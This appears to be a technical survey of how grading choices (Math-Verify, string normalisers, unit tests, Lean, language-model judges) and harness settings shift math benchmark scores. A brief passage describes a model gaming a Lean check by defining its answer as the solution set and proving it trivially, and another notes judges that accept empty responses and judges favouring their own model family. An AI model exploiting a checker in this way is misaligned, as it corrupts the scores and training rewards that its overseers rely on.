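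In practice, parsing often fails before any algebra is done. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) collects problems whose answers are equations, sets, matrices or piecewise functions, and gives three examples of equivalent answers that SymPy failed to match. One pair is −4n`\mathrm{i}` and −4in. Another is a probability density whose conditions are written as "u > 0, v ∈ ℝ" in the reference and as "for u > 0" in the answer. The likelier causes are the two ways of writing i and the extra words. The paper attributes the failures partly to the different order of the terms, but SymPy handles reordering well.

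Math-Verify also accepts wrong answers of this kind. Aggarwal and colleagues sampled 200 pairs of answers on which Math-Verify and o3, an OpenAI model used as a judge, disagreed. Only Math-Verify had called the answers equivalent in half of the pairs, and only o3 had in the other half. Two people labelled each pair and agreed on 168, and o3 was right on 158 of these. The published data implies that Math-Verify had accepted between 83 and 93 wrong answers and rejected between 65 and 75 correct ones. A low Math-Verify score on complex answers is therefore not necessarily an underestimate. These counts don't show which error is more common, because the researchers chose equal numbers of each kind of disagreement.

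Math-Verify is sometimes the stricter grader. In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026) graded the same MATH-500 outputs with Math-Verify and a standard rule-based grader. They counted a problem as solved if the grader accepted any of 20 responses. Switching from the rule-based grader to Math-Verify raised Qwen3-14B's score from 78.0% to 84.4% but lowered DeepSeek-V3.1's from 95.2% to 89.4%. On a harder variant of the benchmark, the switch raised Qwen3-14B's score by 28 points and lowered Kimi-K2's by 11.

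The researchers sampled all twenty attempts at a temperature of 0.05, which makes responses nearly identical, so an answer format that failed once probably failed every time.

One of their examples suggests that missing LaTeX delimiters are a cause. Math-Verify rejected `\dfrac{1}{4}` when the reference was `\frac{1}{4}`, although it normally treats the two commands as equivalent. The prompt had asked for the answer in a field of a structured record, where models often leave out the dollar signs or brackets that mark LaTeX as mathematics. According to Math-Verify's documentation, its LaTeX extraction finds nothing without them. CAMEL-AI's *Source code for camel.verifiers.math_verifier* has an option to add them before it calls Math-Verify, and it reports an error instead of marking the answer wrong when parsing fails.

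### Three graders on the same Qwen3 responses

*Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation*, a blog post from May 2026, tries to separate the effect of the equivalence check from that of extraction. The researchers sampled eight responses per problem from Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, with thinking mode on and a 30,000-token limit. They ran three graders on the same responses, which numbered 4,000 per model on MATH-500.

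The post uses "base" to mean the released Qwen3 models before the researchers trained them to reason more briefly. The term usually means a model trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. Sang, Xu and colleagues explain in an earlier post from the same project, *Answer Format Sensitivity in Qwen3 Math Reasoning Evaluation*, that Qwen3's developers had already fine-tuned the models to put answers in a box.

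The habit of boxing the final answer conflicts with the prompt, which asks for a last line beginning "Answer:". Some responses use both formats, but many use only the box.

| Grader | Extraction | Equivalence check | Qwen3-8B on MATH-500 | Qwen3-14B on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "Answer:" line | Normalised string | 18.55% | 35.05% |
| B | "Answer:" line, or else the box | Normalised string | 78.15% | 71.73% |
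| C | Math-Verify's default | Algebra | 96.35% | 94.53% |

Reading the boxed answer raises Qwen3-8B's score by 59.6 points (2,384 responses), and replacing the string grader with Math-Verify raises it by another 18.2 points (728 responses). The choice of grader also changes which model scores higher. The larger model leads by 16.5 points under grader A, but the smaller one leads by 6.4 points under B and 1.8 points under C.

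The post attributes the 59.6 points to extraction and the 18.2 to equivalence. The first attribution is sound because A and B differ only in extraction, but the size of the extraction effect depends on the set-up. Sang and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B with thinking mode off and a prompt that repeated the format instruction, and a grader like A gave it 60.4%.

The 18.2-point gain is harder to interpret because Math-Verify also extracts answers in its own way. AIME provides a rough check because its answers are whole numbers, so algebra should hardly matter. Moving from B to C still raised AIME scores by 1.25 to 3.33 points. These increases are only three to eight responses out of 240, but they suggest that better extraction or simple formatting also accounts for part of the gain on MATH-500.

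Some of the remaining gain may not require algebra either. The post gives five examples of correct answers that B rejected and C accepted:

| Reference | Model's answer | Simplest method that would match them |
|---|---|---|
| `\frac{1}{2}` | `\left(\dfrac{1}{2}\right)` | String rules |
| 1/2 | 0.5 | Numeric comparison |
| √8 | 2√2 | Numeric comparison |
| (x − 1)² | x² − 2x + 1 | Algebra |
| (p − q)/2 | ½(p − q) | Algebra |

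It is unclear how many of the 728 responses resemble the first row. The post lists a rule that converts `\dfrac` to `\frac` among grader A's normalisation steps, but elsewhere gives this difference as one that string graders miss. NVIDIA's copy of math_dapo has no such rule, but the researchers used their own extended version, which may have had one. If the rule was missing, adding one line of code would have recovered some of the 18.2 points.

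The figure is therefore best read as the gain from replacing this particular string grader with Math-Verify. The post reports no human check of the 728 responses, so Math-Verify may have accepted a few wrong answers, although MATH-500 answers are much simpler than those Aggarwal and colleagues studied. The gap also depends on how a model writes. When the researchers applied the same graders to a model they had trained to be concise, the three scores were much closer.

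### An audit with answers that are equivalent by construction

When graders disagree on real responses, comparing them doesn't show which one is right. Xin avoided this problem by constructing test cases whose correct verdicts are known, so nobody has to label them. The audit rewrites 4,990 reference answers, 2,000 of them synthetic, in 43 ways. Some rewrites preserve the meaning, such as adding a full stop or turning 1/2 into 2/4, so a grader that rejects one has made a false negative error. Others change the meaning, such as adding one to a number. The audit collected 307,420 verdicts from four graders.

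Two of the four graders are configurations of Math-Verify, one that extracts only LaTeX and one that extracts only plain expressions such as 1/2. The third is a string normaliser from the DeepSeek-Math project, and the fourth is the chained grader with the tolerance problem. The table gives the share of equivalent rewrites that each accepted. Its last column is recalculated from the paper's figures.

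| Grader | Pairs counted | Accepted, as published | Accepted out of all 31,266 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| String normaliser | 28,570 | 95.2% | about 87.0% |
| Strings, numbers, then SymPy | 31,266 | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX only | 31,266 | 79.9% | 79.9% |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions only | 22,953 | 53.8% | about 41.7% |

Xin describes the range from 53.8% to 95.2% as a spread "on identical inputs", but the audit did not count the same number of pairs for every grader. It leaves out kinds of rewrite that a grader doesn't claim to handle. For the string normaliser, these are sets and unreduced fractions, and it rejected all 2,696 of them. Leaving them out is reasonable for finding bugs, but someone choosing a grader for MATH needs to know how many correct answers it will reject for any reason. On that measure, the string normaliser no longer ranks first.

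Xin reports that the chained grader was correct on every equivalent pair it judged, and that its only failures were 3,967 pairs on which it crashed or returned no verdict. Yet it disagreed with the string normaliser on only 0.4% of the pairs that both judged, or about 109. Its numeric and algebraic steps therefore accepted very little that string comparison had missed. It returned no verdict on any of the 2,062 unreduced fractions, which those steps are meant to handle. Math-Verify with LaTeX extraction accepted all of these fractions, so the fault probably lies in the chain's parser rather than in SymPy's algebra.

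#### Whitespace and punctuation

In the audit, whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures of Math-Verify's LaTeX configuration and 74.1% of those of its plain-expression configuration. Both configurations rejected `\frac{1}{2}` when it was followed by a full stop or a line break.

However, whitespace and punctuation rewrites made up half of all the equivalent pairs (15,704 of 31,266). The LaTeX configuration rejected 37.2% of them and 37.5% of the 634 rewritten sets, so with equal numbers of each, sets would have caused about as many failures. Xin acknowledges that real models don't produce the rewrites in these proportions. The 93.0% figure therefore depends as much on the mix of rewrites in the test set as on the grader, and can't be used to predict how many points a benchmark score would lose.

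It is also unclear what text the audit passed to Math-Verify. The library is designed to take a full response with the mathematics between markers, as in "The answer is $\frac{1}{2}$.", where the full stop is outside the markers. If the audit passed bare answers, or put the full stop inside the markers, many of the failures would come from the test's own formatting.

The published results give conflicting evidence about which strings Math-Verify received. Its LaTeX configuration accepted all 4,146 rewrites of fraction style, which would be hard to explain if it had received only bare LaTeX. But it accepted just 75.1% of boxed answers, the format its documentation recommends. The released code should show the exact strings, so it is worth checking before citing the whitespace figures.

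The tested configurations also differ from normal use. Xin calls LaTeX-only extraction the library's default, but Hugging Face's documentation says the default combines LaTeX and plain expressions. The audit tested LaTeX and plain-expression extraction separately, and the two disagreed on 49.9% of equivalent pairs. This is good evidence that naming Math-Verify without its settings doesn't identify a grader, but it doesn't show how the combined default would have performed.

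Real model outputs contain a different mixture of answer forms from the audit, so the audit's error rates are not necessarily a lower bound on the roughly 38% false-negative rate that other researchers have reported for real outputs, although Xin suggests they are. The plain-expression configuration rejected 46.2% of the pairs counted for it, which is more than 38%.

### Re-scoring the Open LLM Leaderboard

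The best-known case of a changed grader, on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, predates both of these studies. The leaderboard was a public ranking of open-weight models, and its mathematics test used 1,324 of the hardest problems in MATH. Models saw worked examples and had to end their responses with "Final answer is", the answer, and "I hope it is correct."

Hugging Face replaced this grader in February 2025 and re-evaluated all 3,751 submitted models (*Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify*, 2025). On average, the new grader accepted answers to 61 more problems per model, which raised scores by 4.66 points. Algebra scores rose by 8.27 points, probably because many of the answers are sets or matrices. In extreme cases, models gained nearly 90 points on an algebra subset.

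The gains varied widely. Scores for Qwen models more than doubled. Scores for DeepSeek models almost tripled, mainly because the old grader couldn't read their boxed answers. Nvidia's AceMath models moved to the top of the mathematics ranking. On the overall leaderboard, which combined several subjects, the first four places stayed the same, but many other models climbed 200 places or more.

The old grader already compared answers algebraically with SymPy, but many of its mistakes happened before the comparison. It found no answer in a sentence that gave a triangle's perimeter as "$14 + 7\sqrt{2}$ inches", and it couldn't parse intervals, matrices or 100%. It reduced the equation 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0 to the number 0. If it treated references the same way, it would have accepted any equation that ends in "= 0". Only some of the failures came from the comparison itself, such as failing to match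 1/3 with 0.333333.

Hugging Face presents the higher scores as fairer, and its examples of correct answers that had been marked wrong support that. But the post doesn't measure how many wrong answers the new grader accepted. One example lists 4 as the answer Math-Verify extracted from `\boxed{41}`, which may be a typing error.

In the forum thread *Cannot replicate leaderboard MATH scores*, an outside user also could not reproduce the new scores when running an AceMath model with the newest public version of lm-evaluation-harness. The user's output lists four worked examples per problem, while Hugging Face's post lists five, so the grader may not have been the only difference.

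The leaderboard is no longer active, and Math-Verify has changed since the re-evaluation. The newest version at the time was 0.5.2, according to piwheels' *math-verify* page. Xin tested version 0.9.0, from January 2026. Results for one version may not hold for another, which is one reason to record and pin the version.

### Running the answer

For some tasks, a grader can run the answer instead of comparing it with a reference. For a programming task, the harness runs the program on a set of inputs and checks the outputs, using what are called unit tests. Two programs that look completely different can both pass, but the harness still has to find the code in the response.

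When a grader checks code by running tests, its verdict is only as reliable as those tests. Suppose a model must write a function that finds the median of a list, and every test uses a list of odd length. A function that always returns the middle element of the sorted list passes, even though it is wrong for lists of even length. Xin cites an audit by Rajan (2026) that found this kind of error in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, where the tests for 28.5% of the tasks accepted incorrect fixes.

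Lean, a programming language for mathematics, gives a stronger guarantee. The model writes a proof in Lean, and a small trusted program checks every step. If the check succeeds, the proof establishes the formal statement exactly as written. The check uses no tolerance or notation rules.

Someone must still translate the original problem into that formal statement. If the translation includes conditions that no number can satisfy, any conclusion follows from them, and Lean accepts a proof that has nothing to do with the problem. Such faults occur in published benchmarks. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), cited by Xin, ran automatic checks on five Lean benchmarks and flagged 4,833 possible issues.

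When a problem asks for a value, such as the solution to an equation, a model could define its answer as "the set of all x that satisfy the equation" and prove in one line that this is correct. The formal statement has to rule out such answers. The same difficulty arises with ordinary graders, and Math-Verify's default settings reject an answer that only repeats the inequality the model was asked to solve.

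## Language models as graders

A harness can also use a language model, called a judge, to compare a response with the reference. When grading final answers, the judge only decides whether the response reaches the same answer as the reference. Judges also grade essays, proofs and whole projects, where there is often no single answer to match and disagreement is much larger.

### What a judge reads and returns

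For the coin problem, the harness would fill a prompt template with the question, the reference answer 1/2 and the model's response, and ask the judge for a verdict such as "Correct" or "Incorrect". A judge that reads the whole response both extracts the answer and checks whether it is equivalent to the reference. If the harness sends only the extracted answer, the judge can't correct an extraction error.

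*VerifyBench* (Li, Li et al., 2025) compared grading from the boxed answer alone with grading from the full response. Annotators labelled 3,989 responses by the reasoning model QwQ-32B to hard questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. The grading model xVerify-9B-C matched the human labels on 89.1% of responses when given only the boxed answer, and on 91.0% when given the full response. The responses average 4,553 tokens, so the 1.9-point gain requires processing far more text.

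The reference answer matters more. When Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025), whose benchmark is also called *VerifyBench*, removed the reference answer from the prompt, the accuracy of Qwen3-32B as a judge fell from 95.8% to 78.9%. Without a reference, the judge has to work out the answer itself, but it tends to accept a reference as correct when given one. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) gave judges false solutions to physics questions, and the judges' marks became less accurate. Replacing a rule with a judge is therefore unlikely to correct the scoring errors caused by a wrong answer key.

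Some judges return a verdict at once and others reason first. When Li and colleagues limited the output to eight tokens, the Qwen3 models and the small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs gave no valid verdicts. With a limit of about 4,000 tokens, Qwen3-14B reached 91.1%. Reasoning first doesn't always improve accuracy. In *xVerify* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025), it raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 96.4% to 97.0% on one test set but lowered it from 96.2% to 95.9% on another. It also raised the cost of grading the first set from $13.09 to $20.15.

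The harness must then parse the judge's verdict, so it needs a fallback for when this fails too. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, a 2026 study that compares systems in pairs, treats a comparison as missing if the judge refuses or gives an unreadable verdict. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) excludes the 4.6% of verdicts that could not be parsed. A harness can also ask the judge again, or count the response as wrong. As with unparsed answers, dropping these cases gives a higher score than counting them as wrong. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) includes parsing and fallback behaviour in its definition of a judge's reliability, alongside accuracy and bias.

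Graders can use a third verdict, besides correct and incorrect, to separate failed responses from wrong answers. *CompassVerifier* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses "invalid" for truncated or endlessly repeating responses, refusals and faulty questions. General models were much worse at recognising invalid cases than at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

Judges can also differ because their developers defined correctness differently. Chen and colleagues' annotators accepted a response that was cut off during its final check if it had already given a clear answer, while a clearly truncated response is invalid under Liu and colleagues' guidelines. Chen and colleagues require only mathematical equivalence, but Liu and colleagues reject an equivalent expression that is not fully simplified if the question asked for simplification.

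### Prompted models and models trained to grade

Any general model can act as a judge if its prompt includes grading instructions. The alternative is to train a model on questions, reference answers and responses with known verdicts. Chen and colleagues trained 14 xVerify models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on 43,204 such examples. GPT-4o labelled every example twice. People then checked all the test items but only the harder or disputed training items, so some of GPT-4o's mistakes may remain in the training data.

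The smallest xVerify model was right on 96.9% of 6,122 test items from the datasets used in training, and on 95.5% of 6,468 items from seven other datasets. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 97.5% and 96.4%, about the same as GPT-4o. Math-Verify scored 86.7% and 87.7% on the mathematics questions alone.

Graders score lower on other teams' benchmarks. Yan and colleagues built a balanced set of 2,000 responses, half of them correct, and a hard set of 1,000 on which five strong models had split three to two. Liu and colleagues selected the 2,817 responses in VerifierBench from more than 1.3 million by discarding the ones that judges found easy. The table gives accuracy in percent. The column for Li and colleagues uses full responses and the longer output limit.

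| Grader | Yan and colleagues, balanced (2,000) | Yan and colleagues, hard (1,000) | Li and colleagues (3,989) | VerifierBench (2,817) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject every response | 50.0 | 70.9 | about 55 | about 61 |
| Math-Verify | 67.0 | 76.0 | – | – |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 93.2 | 72.6 | – | 76.4 |
| Qwen3-32B, prompted | 95.8 | 71.8 | 84.7 | 70.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b, prompted | 95.9 | 87.9 | – | – |
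| xVerify-8B-I, trained | 92.0 | 83.1 | 90.1 | 80.8 |
| CompassVerifier-32B, trained | 92.6 | 87.9 | – | 90.8 |

The first row is the accuracy of a program that rejects every response, calculated from the share of correct responses in each set. Some of the other accuracies mean little by comparison. GPT-4o barely beats that program on the hard set, and Math-Verify probably beats GPT-4o there largely because it rejects so many responses. On the balanced set, Math-Verify's accuracy is 67.0% overall, but 85.6% on numbers and 51.6% on free text, which it was not designed to compare.

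Item selection also affects the ranking. Qwen3-32B was one of the five models whose disagreements define the hard set, so its score there understates its general ability. CompassVerifier has an advantage on VerifierBench because its training data came from the same selection process, although the two sets don't overlap. The hard set is a fairer test of CompassVerifier, which ties there with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model not trained specifically for grading.

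Training helps small models most, but the benefit does not transfer fully. The smallest xVerify model scored 82.5% on Yan and colleagues' balanced set, 13 points below its result on Chen and colleagues' unfamiliar datasets. In Li and colleagues' test, every xVerify model tested rejected between 35% and 46% of the correct mathematics answers. The exact figure for the smallest model is unclear because its recall and that of xVerify-9B-C are swapped between two published tables.

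Most of the judges in these tests date from 2024 and 2025, and newer models probably do better. The benchmarks are still in use. *AutoVerifier* (August 2026) tests its grader on VerifierBench and both sets from Yan and colleagues.

### How much short-answer verdicts vary

A judge model's verdict can change because the model is run again, because its prompt or settings change, or because another model replaces it. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) warns against confusing these causes. Repeated runs with one prompt measure only sampling randomness. Measuring sensitivity to wording requires testing several wordings, and checking whether the judge is right requires trusted labels.

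Li and colleagues ran four xVerify models as judges twice, first with an output limit of eight tokens and then with a limit of about 4,000. This is close to repeating the same run, because the models answer with a bare verdict and the higher limit should not affect them. At a temperature of 0.2, each model's overall accuracy changed by less than 0.2 points between the runs. More individual verdicts may have changed than this suggests, since changes in opposite directions cancel out.

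Changing the prompt can matter much more. On Yan and colleagues' hard set, Liu and colleagues compared their own prompt with the one supplied with the benchmark. The switch lowered Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy from 78.5% to about 63%, and DeepSeek-V3's from 81.8% to 78.6%. CompassVerifier-32B, whose training included many rewritten prompts, fell from 89.7% to 86.8%. The xVerify models couldn't follow the unfamiliar instructions at all. The responses in the hard set were chosen because judges disagree about them, so the effect on an ordinary benchmark should be smaller.

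The effect of replacing the judge is best documented for short answers. In their audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, Berriche and colleagues used GPT-5.4 as the judge, although it was also one of the models under test. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then graded the same 437,508 stored outputs from nine models. The two judges agreed on 99.6% of verdicts, and no model's score moved by more than 0.22 points. Agreement was lowest on a true-or-false task because the prompt's format hint and the task differed on whether to use letters or the words "true" and "false". The researchers corrected this mismatch before calculating scores.

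Agreement was lower when the judges gave graded scores for answers drawn from documents. *UniCoRn* (2026) compares Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and GLM-5.2 as judges on 14 datasets. The correlation between their scores for individual answers ranged from 0.89 to 0.98, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. The two judges ranked the tested methods in nearly the same order.

### What agreement statistics can hide

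Two judges that accept nearly everything will agree often even if neither reads the answers. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With p<sub>o</sub> as the observed share of agreements and p<sub>e</sub> as the share expected if each judge kept its acceptance rate but gave verdicts at random,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In *ARE-bench* (2026), a test of research agents, a DeepSeek model and a Qwen model judged the same 9,874 checklist items.

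| | Qwen passes | Qwen fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek passes | 8,043 | 67 | 8,110 |
| DeepSeek fails | 648 | 1,116 | 1,764 |
| Total | 8,691 | 1,183 | 9,874 |

The judges agree on 8,043 + 1,116 = 9,159 items, so p<sub>o</sub> is 0.928. DeepSeek passes 82.1% of items and Qwen 88.0%. By chance, both would pass 0.821 × 0.880 = 0.723 of the items and both would fail 0.179 × 0.120 = 0.021, so p<sub>e</sub> is 0.744. Kappa is then (0.928 − 0.744) / (1 − 0.744), or about 0.72, much lower than the raw agreement of 93%.

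Kappa doesn't show which way the judges disagreed. Here Qwen was more lenient in 648 of the 715 disagreements, and its overall pass rate was 5.9 points higher. There were no human labels to show which judge was right.

If one judge is more lenient than another by the same amount for every model, the ranking may not change, but a difference that affects only one model can change it. Suppose models A and B each answer 500 questions, and one judge accepts 400 answers from each. A second judge gives the same verdicts except that it accepts ten more answers from A. The judges agree on 99% of verdicts, with a kappa of 0.97, but the models tie under the first judge and A leads by two percentage points under the second.

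When a test covers more models, a low overall disagreement rate can hide an even larger shift in one model's score. In Berriche and colleagues' test, the judges disagreed on 0.4% of verdicts across nine models with equal numbers of responses. If all those disagreements had concerned one model and gone in the same direction, its score would have moved by about 3.6 points. The largest reported shift, 0.22 points, is therefore better evidence against favouritism than the kappa of 0.99.

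A judge can favour models from its own family. In *ProactBench* (2026), which scores open-ended conversations, GPT-5.5 ranked first when GPT-5.4 was the judge, but Qwen3.5-397B ranked first when Claude Opus 4.7 or Kimi-K2.6 judged the same responses. GPT-5.5 kept its lead in one category under all three judges, so the original result was not entirely due to the choice of judge.

### Essays, proofs and projects

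The near-perfect agreement on short answers does not extend to longer work. Yeadon and colleagues compared model judges with human markers on several kinds of physics assessment. The Spearman correlation, which measures how closely two markers' rankings match, was above 0.6 for structured questions and above 0.83 for scientific plots, but close to zero for essays. Showing the judges essays with known marks brought their average mark close to the human average but did not improve their ranking of the essays.

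Even experts find it hard to mark proofs consistently. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) had two experts mark 48 deliberately flawed solutions on a scale from 0 to 7. The experts gave the same mark to 58% of the solutions. Their quadratic weighted kappa, a version of kappa that penalises large differences more than small ones, was 0.76. None of the 20 models tested reached that level of agreement with the human marks.

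Judges' agreement with experts also depends on whether a person or a language model wrote the solution. In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) had four judges mark 224 high-school students' solutions step by step. No judge gave the expert's exact score more than 38% of the time, while a second human marker did so on 82% of a sample. On language models' solutions to the same problems, the judges matched the expert on 37% to 68%. These figures are more relevant to a harness, which grades only model outputs, but they are still far below the agreement on final answers.

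Repeated grading runs also vary more on large projects. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*, Alexander (2026) found that the same judge's scores for the same project differed by almost four percentage points on average across three runs. Models also scored their own final projects about nine points higher than other models did.

Dividing a mark into yes-or-no criteria can make it more repeatable. In *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash marked 435 geometry exams four times against 28 yes-or-no criteria, and 94.7% of students got the same pass or fail result all four times. However, *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) reports that essay judges gave consistent scores that were still wrong, with each judge erring in its own direction. Averaging more runs of one judge would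 make its score more precise without removing that error.

Binary criteria don't remove differences between judges either. *MLIRBench* (2026), a benchmark on compilers and hardware, scores explanations as well as answers. On 900 stored responses, removing the reference explanation from the judge's prompt changed model averages by at most 1.02 points out of 100. Using a different judge raised the averages by 1.21 to 6.67 points, though the top three models kept their order. The unevenness of these increases matters more than the leniency, because it could reverse the order of two models with close scores.

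### The case for and against judges

The main argument for judges is that they accept correct answers in forms that the rules don't cover. Chen and colleagues mention "one hundred" for 100, "alpha" for α, and malformed LaTeX. A judge can also accept "sodium chloride" for NaCl. GPT-4o correctly graded 90.8% of the free-text answers in Yan and colleagues' balanced set, compared with 51.6% for Math-Verify. Judges can also be more accurate than rules on complex mathematics, as o3 was on the disputed pairs described earlier.

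Language models are not better graders for every kind of mathematical answer. GPT-4o's accuracy on equations in the same set was only 78.1%. Yan and colleagues found that judges often reject an unsimplified expression because it looks different from the reference, and mark a list of values wrong for its order even when order doesn't matter. An algebra program handles many such cases reliably.

The more serious objection is that judges tend to accept wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a test on MATH-500 in which one judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. A rule-based grader accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones. If those rates held for every model, two models with true accuracies of 80% and 40% would score about 72% and 36% with the rules, but about 74% and 54% with the judge, which would cut the 40-point difference to 20 points.

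Other judges err by rejecting too many correct answers. Gupta and Joshi also describe AceMath-7B-RM, a grading model that accepted 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones, and the xVerify models were similarly strict on Li and colleagues' mathematics questions. Developers therefore need to measure both error rates for the judge they plan to use. Some judges accept responses with no content, which is particularly dangerous when the judge provides a training reward.

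Judges also change over time. A provider may update or withdraw a commercial model, after which nobody can repeat the original grading exactly. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* treats four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 model as four different judges. This is the safe assumption when comparing scores from different months. Open-weight judges avoid the problem if researchers keep the weights and the prompt.

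Using several judges is a common remedy, but it helps less than the number of judges suggests because they make many of the same mistakes. If every pair of judges has errors with correlation ρ, a standard formula for the number of independent judges that would be equally informative is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading judges are equivalent to about two independent votes. Under this formula, that would imply a correlation of about 0.44 between judges. Adding more judges of the same kind would barely help, because at that correlation even an unlimited panel is equivalent to fewer than 2.3 independent judges.

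Another option is to run a rule-based grader first and send only the responses it rejects to a judge. This saves judge calls and recovers many correct answers that the rules reject. But the combined grader accepts every wrong answer that either grader would accept, so its false positive rate is at least as high as that of the judge alone.

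## What else changes between harnesses

Re-scoring stored responses changes only the grader. Rerunning a benchmark in another harness also changes the responses, because harnesses differ in prompts, sampling settings, token limits and the software that runs the model. A gap between two harnesses' scores is therefore weak evidence about their graders unless everything else stayed the same.

In a well-known example from 2023, the Open LLM Leaderboard showed a far lower MMLU score for Meta's LLaMA-65B than its developers' paper had reported. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compared three implementations of the test. LLaMA-65B scored 63.6% with the code from MMLU's creators, 63.7% with HELM and 48.8% with lm-evaluation-harness. Falcon-40B scored 55.8%, 57.1% and 52.7%, so it ranked below LLaMA-65B with the first two implementations and above it with the third.

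The prompts differed slightly, but the bigger cause was probably how each program read an answer. The original code took the most probable of the letters A to D as the model's answer. HELM marked an answer correct only if the right letter was the most probable of all tokens. lm-evaluation-harness compared the probabilities of the full option texts, until its developers changed it to match the original. This difference seldom affects reasoning models, because they write their answers out, but it persists elsewhere. *SafetyRepro* (2026) reports a 21.7-point spread on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, between three harnesses that each scored a different kind of answer.

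### Random variation between runs

A seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator. With a new seed, the model samples different tokens and may reach a different answer. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine open models of 1.5 or 7 billion parameters 20 times each, changing only the seed. They used AIME24, MATH-500 and AMC23 (40 problems from another US school contest), and reported standard deviations in scores of 5 to 15 percentage points.

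Sampling alone can hardly produce a standard deviation of 15 points on these benchmarks. If a model solves problem i with probability p<sub>i</sub>, independently of the other problems, the standard deviation of one run on N problems is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i(1-p_i)} \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

where p is the average of the p<sub>i</sub>. The limit on the right is the binomial estimate, which treats every problem as equally hard. It is highest when p is 50%, at 9.1 points for the 30 problems of AIME24 and 7.9 points for AMC23. The 15 points are more likely the distance between a model's best and worst runs. In a later re-evaluation with ten seeds, Hochlehnert and colleagues' standard deviations were mostly between 3 and 7 points on AIME24. On MATH-500, with three seeds, most were below 2.

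Even these smaller figures make a single AIME run a poor way to compare similar models. *Evaluation is All You Need* (Sun, Lin et al., 2025) reports 64 separate AIME24 scores for R1-Distill-1.5B, a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The scores range from 20.0% to 43.3%, with a mean of 31.2%. Their standard deviation works out at 5.9 points, which is below the binomial limit of 8.5 because some problems are much easier for the model than others.

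Averaging K runs divides the standard deviation by the square root of K, so ten runs would reduce it from 5.9 points to 1.9. Sun and colleagues calculated how many runs would put a score within one point of the model's long-run average with 90% confidence. The number was 73 to 116 for AIME24, depending on the model, and 14 to 28 for the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond. By that standard, even the 64 runs DeepSeek used are too few for AIME24.

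Repeated runs help only if each one uses a new seed. When Sun and colleagues repeated R1-Distill-1.5B's runs with the same seed, the average stayed at its first value in 37 of 48 tests. If a harness resets the seed before every repeat, an average of 16 runs can therefore be no more informative than a single run.

### lighteval against evalchemy

Hochlehnert and colleagues also ran two models on AIME24 in both lighteval and evalchemy. They used the same hardware, sampling settings and three seeds.

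| Harness | R1-Distill-1.5B | s1.1-7B |
|---|---|---|
| lighteval | 26.6% | 22.2% |
| evalchemy | 26.6% | 17.7% |

They describe the differences between frameworks as generally 1 to 2 points, which fits neither model. The gap for s1.1-7B is 4.5 points, but three runs of 30 problems produce only 90 responses, so the two scores correspond to 20 and 16 correct answers. At an average accuracy of 20%, the binomial estimate of the standard error (the typical random error) of the difference is

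$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.2 \times 0.8}{3 \times 30}} \approx 0.060$$

or 6.0 points, which is more than the gap itself. A 95% confidence interval would run from about 7 points in evalchemy's favour to 16 points in lighteval's.

This estimate somewhat exaggerates the noise because the problems are not equally hard. In the later re-evaluation, s1.1-7B's AIME24 scores had a standard deviation of 3.2 points over ten seeds. With that figure, the standard error of the difference would be 2.6 points and the gap would be 1.7 standard errors, still short of the usual threshold of about two. An 80% chance of detecting a real 4.5-point difference would require about 8 runs per harness with the smaller noise estimate and about 40 with the larger one.

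So the experiment doesn't show whether the two harnesses differ, and the tie on the other model is equally weak evidence that they agree. More runs would not isolate the effect of the grader, because the harnesses can differ in their prompt templates as well as their extraction rules. Isolating it would require storing one harness's responses and grading them with both harnesses' graders.

### Sampling settings, prompts and datasets

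The developers of the 21 models in Hochlehnert and colleagues' table used temperatures from 0 to 0.7 and token limits from 3,000 to 32,768. When Hochlehnert and colleagues varied temperature from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, scores changed by up to 15 points. Varying top-p changed them by up to 8 points. Higher temperatures generally gave better but less stable scores, and lower token limits reduced accuracy.

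Some of the temperature effect is probably noise. Suppose temperature made no difference, and a researcher averaged ten runs at each of the 11 settings for a model with R1-Distill-1.5B's variability. The best and worst settings would still differ by about 6 points on average, and the best would be about 3 points above the model's true score. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend tuning the sampling settings for each model and then fixing them across tasks. That is fairer than using one temperature for every model, but anyone who tunes on the benchmark they report will partly be choosing settings that scored well by chance.

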